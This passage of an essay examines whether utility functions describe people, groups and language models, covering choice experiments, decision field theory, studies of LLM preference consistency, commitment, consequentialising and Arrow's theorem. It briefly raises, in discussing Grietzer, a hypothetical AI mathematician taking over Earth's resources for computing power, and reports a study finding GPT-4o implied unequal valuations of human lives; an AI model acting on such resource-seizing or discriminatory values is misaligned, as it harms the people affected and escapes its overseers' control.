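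Thoma's own argument against mental preferences uses the example of someone who drinks coffee on an ordinary morning and tea before an important meeting. A consistent ranking has to distinguish coffee on an ordinary morning from coffee before a meeting, and she doubts that people form attitudes to such detailed options. The drinker just wants the taste one day and steady nerves the next. Franz Dietrich and Christian List define mental states more broadly, as anything that plays a certain causal role linking an agent's perceptions, other states and actions. Under that definition, the whole process that leads to coffee on one day and tea on another could count as the preference, even if the drinker is unaware of most of it. Guala likewise treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs, and attributes them to committees, animals and robots as well as people.

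The disagreement matters for prediction. If we watch the drinker only on free days, "prefers coffee to tea" correctly summarises every choice we see. But it is wrong as a claim about what produces those choices, and it will predict the wrong drink on the first morning with a meeting.

### People with crossing budgets

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), the economist Syngjoo Choi and colleagues tested 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The exchange rate between the accounts varied across decisions, so the budget lines crossed.

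The average score was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent on average. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and this association remained after controlling for other differences between households.

So a utility function describes many of these people fairly well but few of them perfectly. A high score doesn't show that someone chose well, though. A person who put everything into the same account every time would score 1, even though the other account was just as likely to pay and often offered more.

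### Asking in another way, and adding an option

Choi's participants answered the same kind of question 25 times. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to compare bets in two different ways. One of their pairs was:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

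The average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose between the bets in each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

If someone prices the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $4 but prefers the safer bet, and these prices are what the bets are worth to her, then her preferences form a cycle. She ranks the long shot level with $5, $5 above $4, $4 level with the safer bet, and the safer bet above the long shot.

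The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this result. They considered many other explanations, including a lack of real incentives and the experimenters being psychologists. People who had chosen the safer bet gave the long shot a higher price 56 per cent of the time with no money at stake, and 70 per cent of the time with real money. The opposite reversal was far rarer, whereas careless mistakes should have produced both kinds at more similar rates.

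Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman concluded in 1990, however, that only about a tenth of the reversals came from cyclic preferences, and that most arose because people overprice long shots. They probably do so because naming a sum of money draws attention to the size of the prize. Choosing and pricing may then each produce a fairly orderly ranking, but the two rankings differ, and nothing in the model determines which one is the person's preference.

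Adding an option can also change a choice. Itamar Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2 per cent chose it, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46 per cent. Unlike Sen's dinner guest, who leaves the last apple out of politeness, these people had no obvious reason to care about the extra option.

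Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) found a similar effect in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with no brain or neurons, so an organism can show the effect without anything like human reasoning. The slime mould feeds on oatmeal and avoids light. Offered food with 5 per cent oatmeal in the light and food with 3 per cent in the dark, it showed no clear preference. When the experimenters added food with 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark, it rarely chose the new food, but it now favoured the 3 per cent food. Its choices between pairs of foods were transitive, so a test of pairs alone would have suggested a fixed ranking.

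### A preference that builds up over time

Decision field theory, published by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend in 1993, describes how such choices could arise without a stored ranking of the options. While someone deliberates, her attention moves between considerations, each of which pushes her towards an option. A preference state adds up the pushes, and she chooses when it reaches a threshold. In the original theory, attention moves between uncertain events. A 2001 version by Busemeyer, Townsend and Robert Roe handles more than two options and lets attention move between attributes, such as price and quality.

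For two options A and B, a simple form of the update is

P(t + 1) = (1 − s) × P(t) + V(t + 1)

P is her preference state, which is positive when she favours A. V is A's advantage over B on the attribute she is attending to at that moment, and s is the rate at which earlier considerations fade.

Suppose flat A scores 3 for rent and 1 for quiet, while flat B scores 1 for rent and 3 for quiet. V is then 2 when she thinks about rent and −2 when she thinks about quiet. Let s be 0.2, and let her take A at 3 or above and B at −3 or below. If she thinks about rent, quiet, rent and rent again, the state moves as follows:

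1. 0.8 × 0 + 2 = 2
2. 0.8 × 2 − 2 = −0.4
3. 0.8 × (−0.4) + 2 = 1.68
4. 0.8 × 1.68 + 2 = 3.344

She takes flat A. If she had thought about quiet twice in a row, the state would have gone to −2 and then −3.6, and she would have taken flat B after two steps, even though the scores were the same. Because attention moves partly at random, the theory predicts how often she will choose each flat and how long she will take.

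The online essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* explains other parts of the theory. More important decisions have a higher threshold, so they take longer. Past experience can make the state start nearer one option, which favours the status quo when time is short. Attention to consequences also increases as the moment of commitment approaches, and it rises more steeply for bad consequences than for good ones.

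Now add flat C, which scores 2 for rent and 0 for quiet, so it is worse than A on both. An option's push is now its score minus the average score of the other two. In the 2001 version, similar options also inhibit each other, so we subtract a tenth of C's state from A's at each step, and a tenth of A's from C's. If attention divides evenly between rent and quiet, the average push is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C:

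| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.85 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.22 | −2.58 |

Without C, evenly divided attention would leave A and B tied. C's state is negative, so subtracting part of it raises A. Flat C helps A in the same way that the less attractive pen helped the Cross pen.

### Different in kind, or just noisy?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used decision field theory in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) to argue that deciding may differ in kind from calculating utilities. He objected that theories based on expected utility do not explain where utilities come from, treat them as static, and largely leave out the wavering and the time that go into a decision. A calculation looks up values, combines them and compares the results, and it doesn't matter how long each step takes. He thought deliberation might be more like James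 Watt's governor for steam engines. As the engine speeds up, the governor's spinning arms rise and close a valve, which slows the engine. The arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and no part measures the speed and works out a correction.

Our being able to work through the theory by hand doesn't refute him, since astronomers can calculate the orbits of planets that do no calculating. A better objection is that Busemeyer and Townsend built their theory by starting from expected utility and relaxing it in stages, letting attention fluctuate, then letting samples build up, and so on. Each stage is a special case of the next, which makes the difference look more like one of degree. As *Applying utility functions* notes, the payoffs also stay fixed in the 1993 theory. The theory doesn't need a stored ranking of options, but it still needs an evaluation of their consequences.

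Defenders of utility can also reply by adding noise to the model. In a random utility model, each option's utility varies from one occasion to the next, and the agent takes whichever is highest at the time. This makes some inconsistent choices likely, especially between options of similar value. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed evidence of intransitive choice in 2011 and found that serious violations of transitivity are rare once one allows for this kind of variation. If the difference in utility instead drives a running total towards a threshold, the model also predicts that close decisions take longer. Simple models have practical advantages too, since, as a commenter on the essay points out, economists predict well that higher prices reduce demand without describing anyone's deliberation.

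A random utility model can't explain the Cross pen result, however, unless utilities depend on the menu. Any ranking that puts the Cross pen first among the three options also puts it above the cash when the other pen is absent. Adding the other pen therefore can't raise the Cross pen's share, even in a group of people with different rankings. But Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that the effect of adding a third option mostly disappears when people see or taste the options instead of reading numbers about them. A noisy ranking may be good enough for many ordinary choices, and a model such as decision field theory is more useful where a third option does shift people's choices.

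### Language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on large language models in *Utility Engineering*. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the language model should pick the first about 76 per cent of the time.

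Random answers would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' answers did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility, and in open-ended questions the largest named their highest-utility option over 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

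A forced choice cannot record indifference or a gap in the ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model may answer that it is indifferent. They also gave five models an opinion survey and changed only its format, for example by reversing the order of the answer options. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

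Rewording does not always matter this much. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three models made clinical decisions from short case descriptions. Paraphrasing the parts about values changed fewer than 9 per cent of decisions on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3 per cent that changed when the question was repeated unaltered. Reversing what the patient wanted changed far more. But in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), switching between describing the same probabilities as gains and as losses changed the category of advice in 56.5 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 32.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), paraphrasing also changed estimates of what models would pay for hotel features, most of all for Llama.

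The task around a question can affect a model's choices more than the question's wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The categories of outcome stayed in broadly the same order, but rankings within categories changed, and exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treats one life in one region as worth two in another, a shift of that size would make it worth about five, or less than one. A modeller could restore consistency by making the task part of the outcome, but would then need a separate set of values for each kind of task.

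Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, nearly repeated Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment. They asked six models to judge what a person with stated wishes would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model answers $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the tickets cost $360 and $420, the second is the better deal by $40. The model should therefore also answer $40 when asked how much the second ticket's price would have to rise to make the two offers equally good. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, and gave opposite results about which offer was better in 2 to 12.5 per cent. Ford and colleagues did not test people on the same items, so it's unclear whether the models are less consistent than the humans they stand in for.

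Noise around one ranking might still explain some of this. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that idea on seven models. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, a single ranking with the same noise for every item implies that A beats C at least 70 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. The random utility model in *Utility Engineering* lets some outcomes have wider bell curves than others, so it can break the rule without a cycle. But it can't produce a cycle like one that Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, that model usually picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old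 woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer draws on one of several consistent rankings, and this often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 in Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 in DeepSeek-R1 14B, with 2.6 for human respondents. These rankings need not be different sets of values, because the effective number was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people, a question with a correct answer.

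Even a stable ranking may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and these rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, close to chance. The models had room to improve, because urging them to do well produced the better work 76.8 per cent of the time. Perhaps they did not believe in the sponsor, just as Tony did not believe that Pizza Vesuvio was open. But they did not ignore the promised outcomes entirely, since work done for a harmful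 cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

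## Acting from rules, roles and practices

Someone can have a consistent ranking of outcomes and still act for a reason unrelated to that ranking. She may keep a promise because she made it, or point out a billing mistake in her favour, without asking which outcome she likes best. Several writers think that much reasonable action is like this. The usual reply is that a modeller can rewrite any such rule as a ranking, as long as the outcomes include who does what.

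### Sympathy and commitment

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. He did not believe this of most people, whom he considered "impure" egoists. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) asked why the assumption had survived anyway. One reason is that economists can make it true by definition, by treating whatever utility function fits a person's choices as a measure of her interest. A consistent altruist then maximises her own utility just as a consistent egoist does. Sen objected that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare may be only one.

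Amartya Sen distinguished two ways in which other people can matter to a choice. If knowing that a government tortures prisoners makes you sick, that is sympathy. If knowing it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, contrast both with narrow self-interest, where a person's welfare depends only on the goods she enjoys herself.

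Sen called action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because relieving someone else's pain also relieves your own. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that you may act to help that person and feel better only as a side effect.

In one of Sen's examples, two boys find two apples, one large and one small. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which he would have taken, and when the first says the small one, tells him he has nothing to complain about. That would be a good answer if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large one. His annoyance suggests that he would have chosen the small one only out of good manners. *Sen's Apples* uses the story to explain commitment as following a social norm to one's own disadvantage.

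In the simplest case of commitment, a person knowingly chooses something that is worse for her than another option. But a committed choice may also be the best one for her. A witness who benefits from telling the truth in court still acts from commitment if she would have told the truth even when it made her worse off. Peacock concludes that commitment differs from sympathy in the person's reason for choosing, not in how much welfare she expects. Someone who sees only the choice therefore can't tell whether it came from commitment or sympathy.

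Commitment therefore breaks the link between choice and welfare, but it doesn't rule out a preference ordering. Under Arrow's rule that outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, the witness can rank telling the truth above lying. Sen wanted a larger change, so *Rational Fools* proposes replacing the single ranking with a structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. For example, a smoker may rank smoking above not smoking but wish she had the opposite ranking.

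Sen's later paper *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* (2005) takes this further, arguing that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. Suppose a library user keeps quiet so that a stranger can read a book she considers worthless. She makes room for his reading, although it isn't one of her goals. The philosopher Philip Pettit found this hard to accept, because someone who deliberately makes room for another person's plans seems to have made that her goal. The disagreement is partly about the word "goal", but it also affects the model, since on Pettit's view her preference ranking includes following the rule.

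### What someone like me does

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished two ways of deciding. In the logic of consequences, a person asks what she can do, what each option would lead to, and which result she values most. In the logic of appropriateness, she asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what someone like her does in a situation like this.

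Suppose an examiner recognises the handwriting of a friend's daughter on a script. She passes the script to a colleague because examiners don't mark people they know. She can do this without comparing the likely results. March and Olsen accept that most actions involve both following rules and weighing consequences. An exam board may have adopted the rule for its consequences, for instance, and the rule doesn't determine which colleague gets the script.

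Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors turned this logic into a model of the mind in 2024. In their model, a person decides by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. The beginning of the pattern contains the situation, relevant memories and the person's idea of who she is. For the examiner, the beginning might be "an examiner finds that she knows the candidate, so she", and the continuation "passes the script to a colleague". The person does not compare the value of different results at any step.

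People learn these patterns from their culture. Leibo and his co-authors distinguish explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, which they follow but cannot state. A new rule from the exam board can change the examiner's behaviour as soon as she reads it, because it becomes part of the pattern she is completing. Her sense of how to speak to a nervous candidate changes more slowly, through experience and other people's approval or disapproval.

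A network of this kind gives each possible continuation a probability, so a modeller could still rank the examiner's actions. But the ranking would show how likely each action is for someone in her position, and an action can be likely without anyone thinking it better. The ranking would also change with the role, which fits the finding that language models made different trade-offs when the choice was part of writing a news article or a school essay.

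The logic of appropriateness, like utility, can become empty if it is made to fit any action afterwards. If the examiner marks the script after all, an observer can say that she acted as a loyal friend. To predict what she will do, we need to know beforehand which role she will see herself in. The model also does not justify the norms it describes, since people can complete a cruel pattern as easily as a kind one.

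In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors describe preferences as something people construct from their values, norms and other reasons. A manager who ranks one job applicant above another may be responding to skill, loyalty or prejudice. The ranking is the same in each case, but the reason behind it affects what should change it and how much weight other people should give it. The paper therefore argues that developers should align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with the preferences of its user or of humanity as a whole. The people affected would negotiate those standards. This would give an assistant grounds for refusing a request even when its user strongly prefers that it comply, but the people negotiating would still have to settle their own conflicts of value.

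### What the calculation needs first

The psychologist Barry Schwartz criticises the model as a guide to making decisions. *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions* summarises part of a 2025 book he wrote with the philosopher Richard Schuldenfrei. His example is how to spend a free Saturday. One could work out the expected utility of a day at the beach from its value in sun and in rain and the chance of each.

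Before doing this sum, a person has to decide which options to consider, how much of the rest of life to leave out, and how to put very different things on one scale. Schwartz calls this framing. In a casino, the rules of the game already provide the frame because they make the bets, odds and prizes clear. On a free Saturday, a person may see the day as time off and compare the beach with the cinema. She may also see it as her first chance in weeks to visit her father, and then she sees the beach differently even though the forecast is the same.

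Psychologists usually treat framing as a source of mistakes, because describing the same gamble differently changes what people choose. Schwartz thinks they overlook how much rational choice theory depends on framing. Without a frame there is nothing to calculate, and the theory gives little guidance on which frame to use. Comparing frames by expected utility would not help, because that comparison would need its own options and values. He also thinks theories of bounded rationality don't go far enough, because they allow for people's limited time and attention but keep the calculation as the ideal.

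Defenders of decision theory can accept most of this. Poole and Mackworth leave the description of outcomes to the modeller, and a theory of consistent choice doesn't have to explain how people come to see their options. Schwartz's alternative, which he calls intelligent reflection, is vague, and he admits that no rules distinguish it from unintelligent reflection. His argument is strong against treating the calculation as a complete standard for good decisions, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong once someone has framed the decision well.

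### Promoting mathematics mathematically

No rule determines which theorem a mathematician should try to prove next. In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer argues that the mathematician is taking part in a practice rather than aiming at a final goal. A practice, a term he adapts from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, is a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. In the practices that interest Grietzer, actions that meet the standards well also tend to make more such actions possible. For example, a clear proof can teach other mathematicians a technique and improve their sense of what a good proof is.

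His formula for how people act within a practice is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness by being kind.

Grietzer relies on an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao about what makes mathematics good. Elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems all count as good, but Tao noticed that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with the others. He thought the best work belongs to a larger story that leads to more good mathematics.

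When a piece of mathematics fits into a larger story, it can lead to more elegant proofs and strong theorems. Tao took this usefulness as a sign that there is one kind of mathematical excellence, of which elegance and the rest are aspects. Someone who wanted to separate final goals from instrumental ones could say instead that the proofs and theorems are the final goals, and that fitting into a larger story is a means to getting more of them. Grietzer thinks this reverses Tao's reasoning. On the usual view, if something we value for itself turns out to be useful, we may suspect that we valued it only for its usefulness. Grietzer hears Tao's reasoning when physicists defend quantum physics by pointing to its applications, without meaning that the applications are all it is worth.

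Grietzer also thinks that proving theorems can't be valuable only in itself or only for its results. If it had value only in itself, it would be a kind of ritual, and it would not matter whether it advanced mathematics. If it had value only for its results, those results would have to be something other than mathematics, and it is hard to say what. Grietzer compares mathematics to the health of a tiger. A healthy tiger tends to stay healthy for the next five minutes, and this is part of what being healthy means. John Dewey had earlier rejected a fixed division between means and ends.

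Doing good mathematics coincides with promoting mathematics only in ordinary circumstances, and only among mathematical actions. If a billionaire promised 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would promote mathematics more than any proof, but it would not be excellent mathematics. Fraud, bribery and propaganda can also promote a practice from outside it. Grietzer cites an argument by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably use such methods. Scientists who promote science scientifically submit their work to other scientists, whose judgement can correct the submitting scientists' ideas about where the field should go.

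For virtues such as kindness, Grietzer offers a more exact rule. An action gets one score for how kind it is and another for how much kindness it will lead to, and the second score has a lower maximum. Suppose the maximums are 10 and 3. A kind act that scores 9 now and 1 for the future totals 10. A cruel act that would produce enormous kindness later totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent refuses it. But the agent would choose an act that scores 8 now and 3 for the future over the first act, because it totals 11.

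This rule is a utility function, and Grietzer concedes that one can describe people who act from practices as maximising expected utility. He objects that the function looks unnatural, because it uses concepts that already mix actions with their results. He mainly argues against a narrower model, in which the value of a whole history hardly depends on whether the agent herself performs a certain action, if everything else in the history stays the same. An agent who fits this model would commit the cruel act.

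The proposal needs a way to say where a practice ends. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it searches for new papers, or when it takes over the Earth's resources for computing power. He thinks practices have natural boundaries but also need supporting activities, such as raising money or maintaining buildings. In his view, virtues such as honesty and kindness have to govern all of these. Bad practices can also promote themselves. In a family feud, a well-planned revenge leads to more revenge. Grietzer treats self-promotion as only one condition of excellence, so he needs some other reason to prefer mathematics to feuding.

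### Rewriting rules as rankings

Moral philosophers call the main reply "consequentialising". To consequentialise a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes in which the acts that the theory permits are exactly those with the best outcomes. James Dreier described the method: take whatever the theory considers relevant about an act and count it among the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If it forbids this absolutely, no amount of any other good can make up for a broken promise. (That ranking may have no utility function, for the same reason as the factory manager's.)

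This also works for the examiner, who can rank "I mark the script" below "my colleague marks it". The earlier construction gave every policy a utility function over histories, so it seems that any case could be handled this way.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that some moral theories do resist it. He takes consequentialism to require exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, such that the right options in any choice are all and only the highest-ranked ones. A theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

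- Agent neutrality: which worlds it is right to choose from a given set does not depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice has at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

Any theory based on such a ranking clearly meets the conditions. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking from choices between two options, where y is at least as good as x if y is right when those are the only two. The ranking is complete because one of the two is always right. To see that it is transitive, suppose it were not:

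1. B is right in a choice between A and B, and C is right in a choice between B and C, but only A is right in a choice between A and C.
2. Now offer all three. By dominance, C is wrong, because A is available.
3. If B were right, then dominance would make C wrong in the choice between B and C. But C is right there, so B is wrong.
4. If A were right, then B would be wrong in the choice between A and B. But B is right there, so A is wrong.
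5. No option is right, which contradicts the second condition.

Agent neutrality then makes the ranking the same for everyone.

Some familiar views break these conditions. Many people think you must not kill one person even to stop someone else from killing two. On that view, if the choice is between a world where only I violate someone's rights and one where only you do, I must choose the second and you must choose the first, which breaks agent neutrality. A theory that absolutely forbids breaking promises creates a dilemma for anyone who has made two promises and can't keep both.

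Theories that require only a good enough result can violate dominance. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the greatest well-being available. When the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the best one, the threshold falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right even though the option worth 100 is still available.

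The obvious response is to give each person a separate ranking, but Brown answers that this abandons the idea of a single good that everyone should maximise. He also rejects ranking combinations of a world and a person. No choice compares my combinations with yours, so many rankings fit the same theory, and his definition requires exactly one. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, disputes the conclusion even for morality, arguing that a theory with one agent-neutral measure of value can include constraints on what each agent may do. Brown's point matters much less for decision theory, because a preference ordering belongs to one agent and nobody expects other agents to share it.

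Brown's proof also assumes that any agent could face any set of worlds, which he admits is unrealistic. If you and I could never bring about the same world, agent neutrality rules nothing out. Dominance also rules nothing out if the description of a world includes the options the agent had, because the option worth 80 is then a different outcome in each of the two choices. So for a single agent, these two limits disappear once the modeller describes outcomes in enough detail, as with the guest and the last apple.

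Moral dilemmas are harder to remove. A complete ranking of a finite set of options always has at least one top option. If a person has made two promises and can keep only one, the ranking can represent which she will keep, but not her judgement that she will do wrong either way.

### The same verdict for a different reason

Even a ranking that matches every verdict may leave out why the agent acts. Brown deliberately sets this question aside. His definition requires that an act be right exactly when its outcome is best, but not that it be right because its outcome is best. He compares a matching theory to the work of a painter who is supposed to paint a red house blue but instead builds a blue copy, leaving the original red.

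Brown suggests that the consequentialist define "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised. The same thing is then good under both the original theory and its copy, because both imply that it ought to be maximised. But if we have to know which acts are right before we can know what is good, the ranking can't explain why those acts are right.

The modeller also has to know the rule that examiners don't mark people they know in order to rank the examiner's option "I mark the script" low enough. If the examiner later judges an essay competition and a friend enters, the rule already suggests that she shouldn't judge the friend's essay, but the ranking of scripts needs a new entry to cover it. To test whether she only wants fewer biased marks overall, one could tell her that marking this script herself would stop two other examiners from marking their friends' scripts. If she refuses, the modeller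 can rank "I mark the script" lower still, but only after learning from her refusal what she was committed to.

A ranking is more useful when the rule gives no clear answer. Suppose the examiner thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the handwriting is the girl's, and passing on the script would delay everyone's results by a week. She can't tell from the rule "Examiners don't mark people they know" how sure she has to be. She has to weigh a small chance of bias against a delay that is certain, and expected utility gives her a way to do it.

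## Parts, persons and groups as rival units

The examiner who won't mark the script of a friend's daughter has preferences. The exam board that employs her may have preferences too, and some theories assign separate preferences to competing motives within her. A modeller has to pick one of these as the modelling unit, the system to which the model assigns preferences. The choice matters because people with orderly rankings can form a group that has no orderly ranking, and an agent with gaps in its ranking can consist of parts whose rankings have no gaps.

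### Three friends and one holiday

Suppose Mia, Noah and Olga want to go on holiday together, and they rank three cities as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Noah | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Olga | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Each friend's ranking is complete and transitive, but if the friends vote on the cities two at a time, Cardiff beats Bangkok, Bangkok beats Amsterdam and Amsterdam beats Cardiff. This is a cycle like the company board's, and it gives the majority the same cyclic preferences as the traveller in the money pump. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) works through it with three voters. Larger groups can produce the same cycle. In the encyclopedia's *Social Choice Theory*, a third of a group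 holds each ranking, and every vote goes two to one.

A dealer could exploit the friends in the same way as the traveller. Each would vote for two of the swaps and against the third, so none of them would accept all three alone.

The outcome also depends on the order of voting. If they first choose between Cardiff and Bangkok, Cardiff wins and then loses to Amsterdam. If they start with Bangkok and Amsterdam, Bangkok wins and then loses to Cardiff. The city that enters last always wins, so an observer who saw only the final choice would learn more about the order of voting than about the group's preferences.

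Perhaps the friends should count their votes differently. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, studied a method that, with three options, gives two points to a person's first choice, one to the second and none to the third. Each city gets three points, so the group is indifferent between them, which is at least an ordering. But suppose Mia moves Bangkok below Amsterdam. Cardiff still has three points and Bangkok now has two, so the group prefers Cardiff to Bangkok because Mia changed how she ranks Bangkok against Amsterdam, although nobody changed how they rank Cardiff against Bangkok.

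Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every procedure has some fault of this kind. If there are at least three options and at least two people, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
- The group ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
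- No single person's strict preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Majority voting on pairs breaks the second condition, and Borda's method breaks the last.

The theorem still allows many groups to have an ordering. Majority voting produces no cycle if the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With three such options, nobody ranks the middle one last. Each of the friends' cities is somebody's last choice, so the cities can't be arranged along such a line. In *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, Morreau leaves this point for readers to check.

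Arrow also restricted procedures to rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The procedure therefore can't reflect that Cardiff may be Mia's dream but only Olga's second-best option.

### Courts and companies

One could conclude that only a group's members have preferences, not the group itself. The political scientist William Riker leaned toward this view when he argued that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue instead that some groups are agents in their own right. For them, a system is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a way of turning both into action. Companies, governments and universities can have all three.

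Their argument starts from judgements rather than preferences. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* discusses a court that must grant a retrial if the trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
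| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority wants a retrial even though each of the two possible grounds for one is rejected by a different majority. List and Pettit proved that this problem, like Condorcet's, is general. Under some plausible conditions, a group can't always follow its members' views on each question and also keep its own judgements consistent.

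A court that has to give reasons must resolve this conflict. It can vote on each of the two grounds and derive the verdict from the results. It then refuses the retrial even though two of the three judges support it, and Judges A and B must stand by a ruling that each of them thinks is wrong. The members' votes still determine what the court does, but we can't predict its verdict just from what most of them think the verdict should be.

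Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the conditions in this kind of proof aren't a natural description of how groups reach their judgements, and they point to deliberation within the group. The judges may discuss the confession before voting, for instance, and one of them may change her mind. The court example also falls short of the full conclusion, because it shows only that a group's official judgements can differ from those of most members. Someone who doubts that courts have beliefs can accept that and still describe the ruling as the result of a voting procedure.

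### Asking what we should do

A different argument for groups as agents comes from game theory. In the game of Hi-Lo, two players each choose "Hi" or "Lo" without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ.

Standard game theory doesn't identify Hi as the right choice, even though it seems obvious. Each player looks for the best reply to what the other will do, which is to match the other's choice. Hi is better if the chance that the other player chooses it is above 1/3, but her choice depends on what she expects in turn. If both players expect Lo and choose it, each is making a best reply, so best-reply reasoning leaves both matching outcomes open.

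The philosopher Susan Hurley and the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden questioned the assumption that the individual is the only unit that can reason about what to do. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Gold and Sugden's *Theories of Team Agency* sets out such reasoning as explicit steps from premises to a conclusion about action. For Hi-Lo, the steps are roughly these:

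1. The two of us form a team, each of us identifies with it, and we both know this.
2. Together we must bring about one of the four combinations of choices.
3. Both choosing Hi is the best combination for the team.
4. So each of us should choose Hi.

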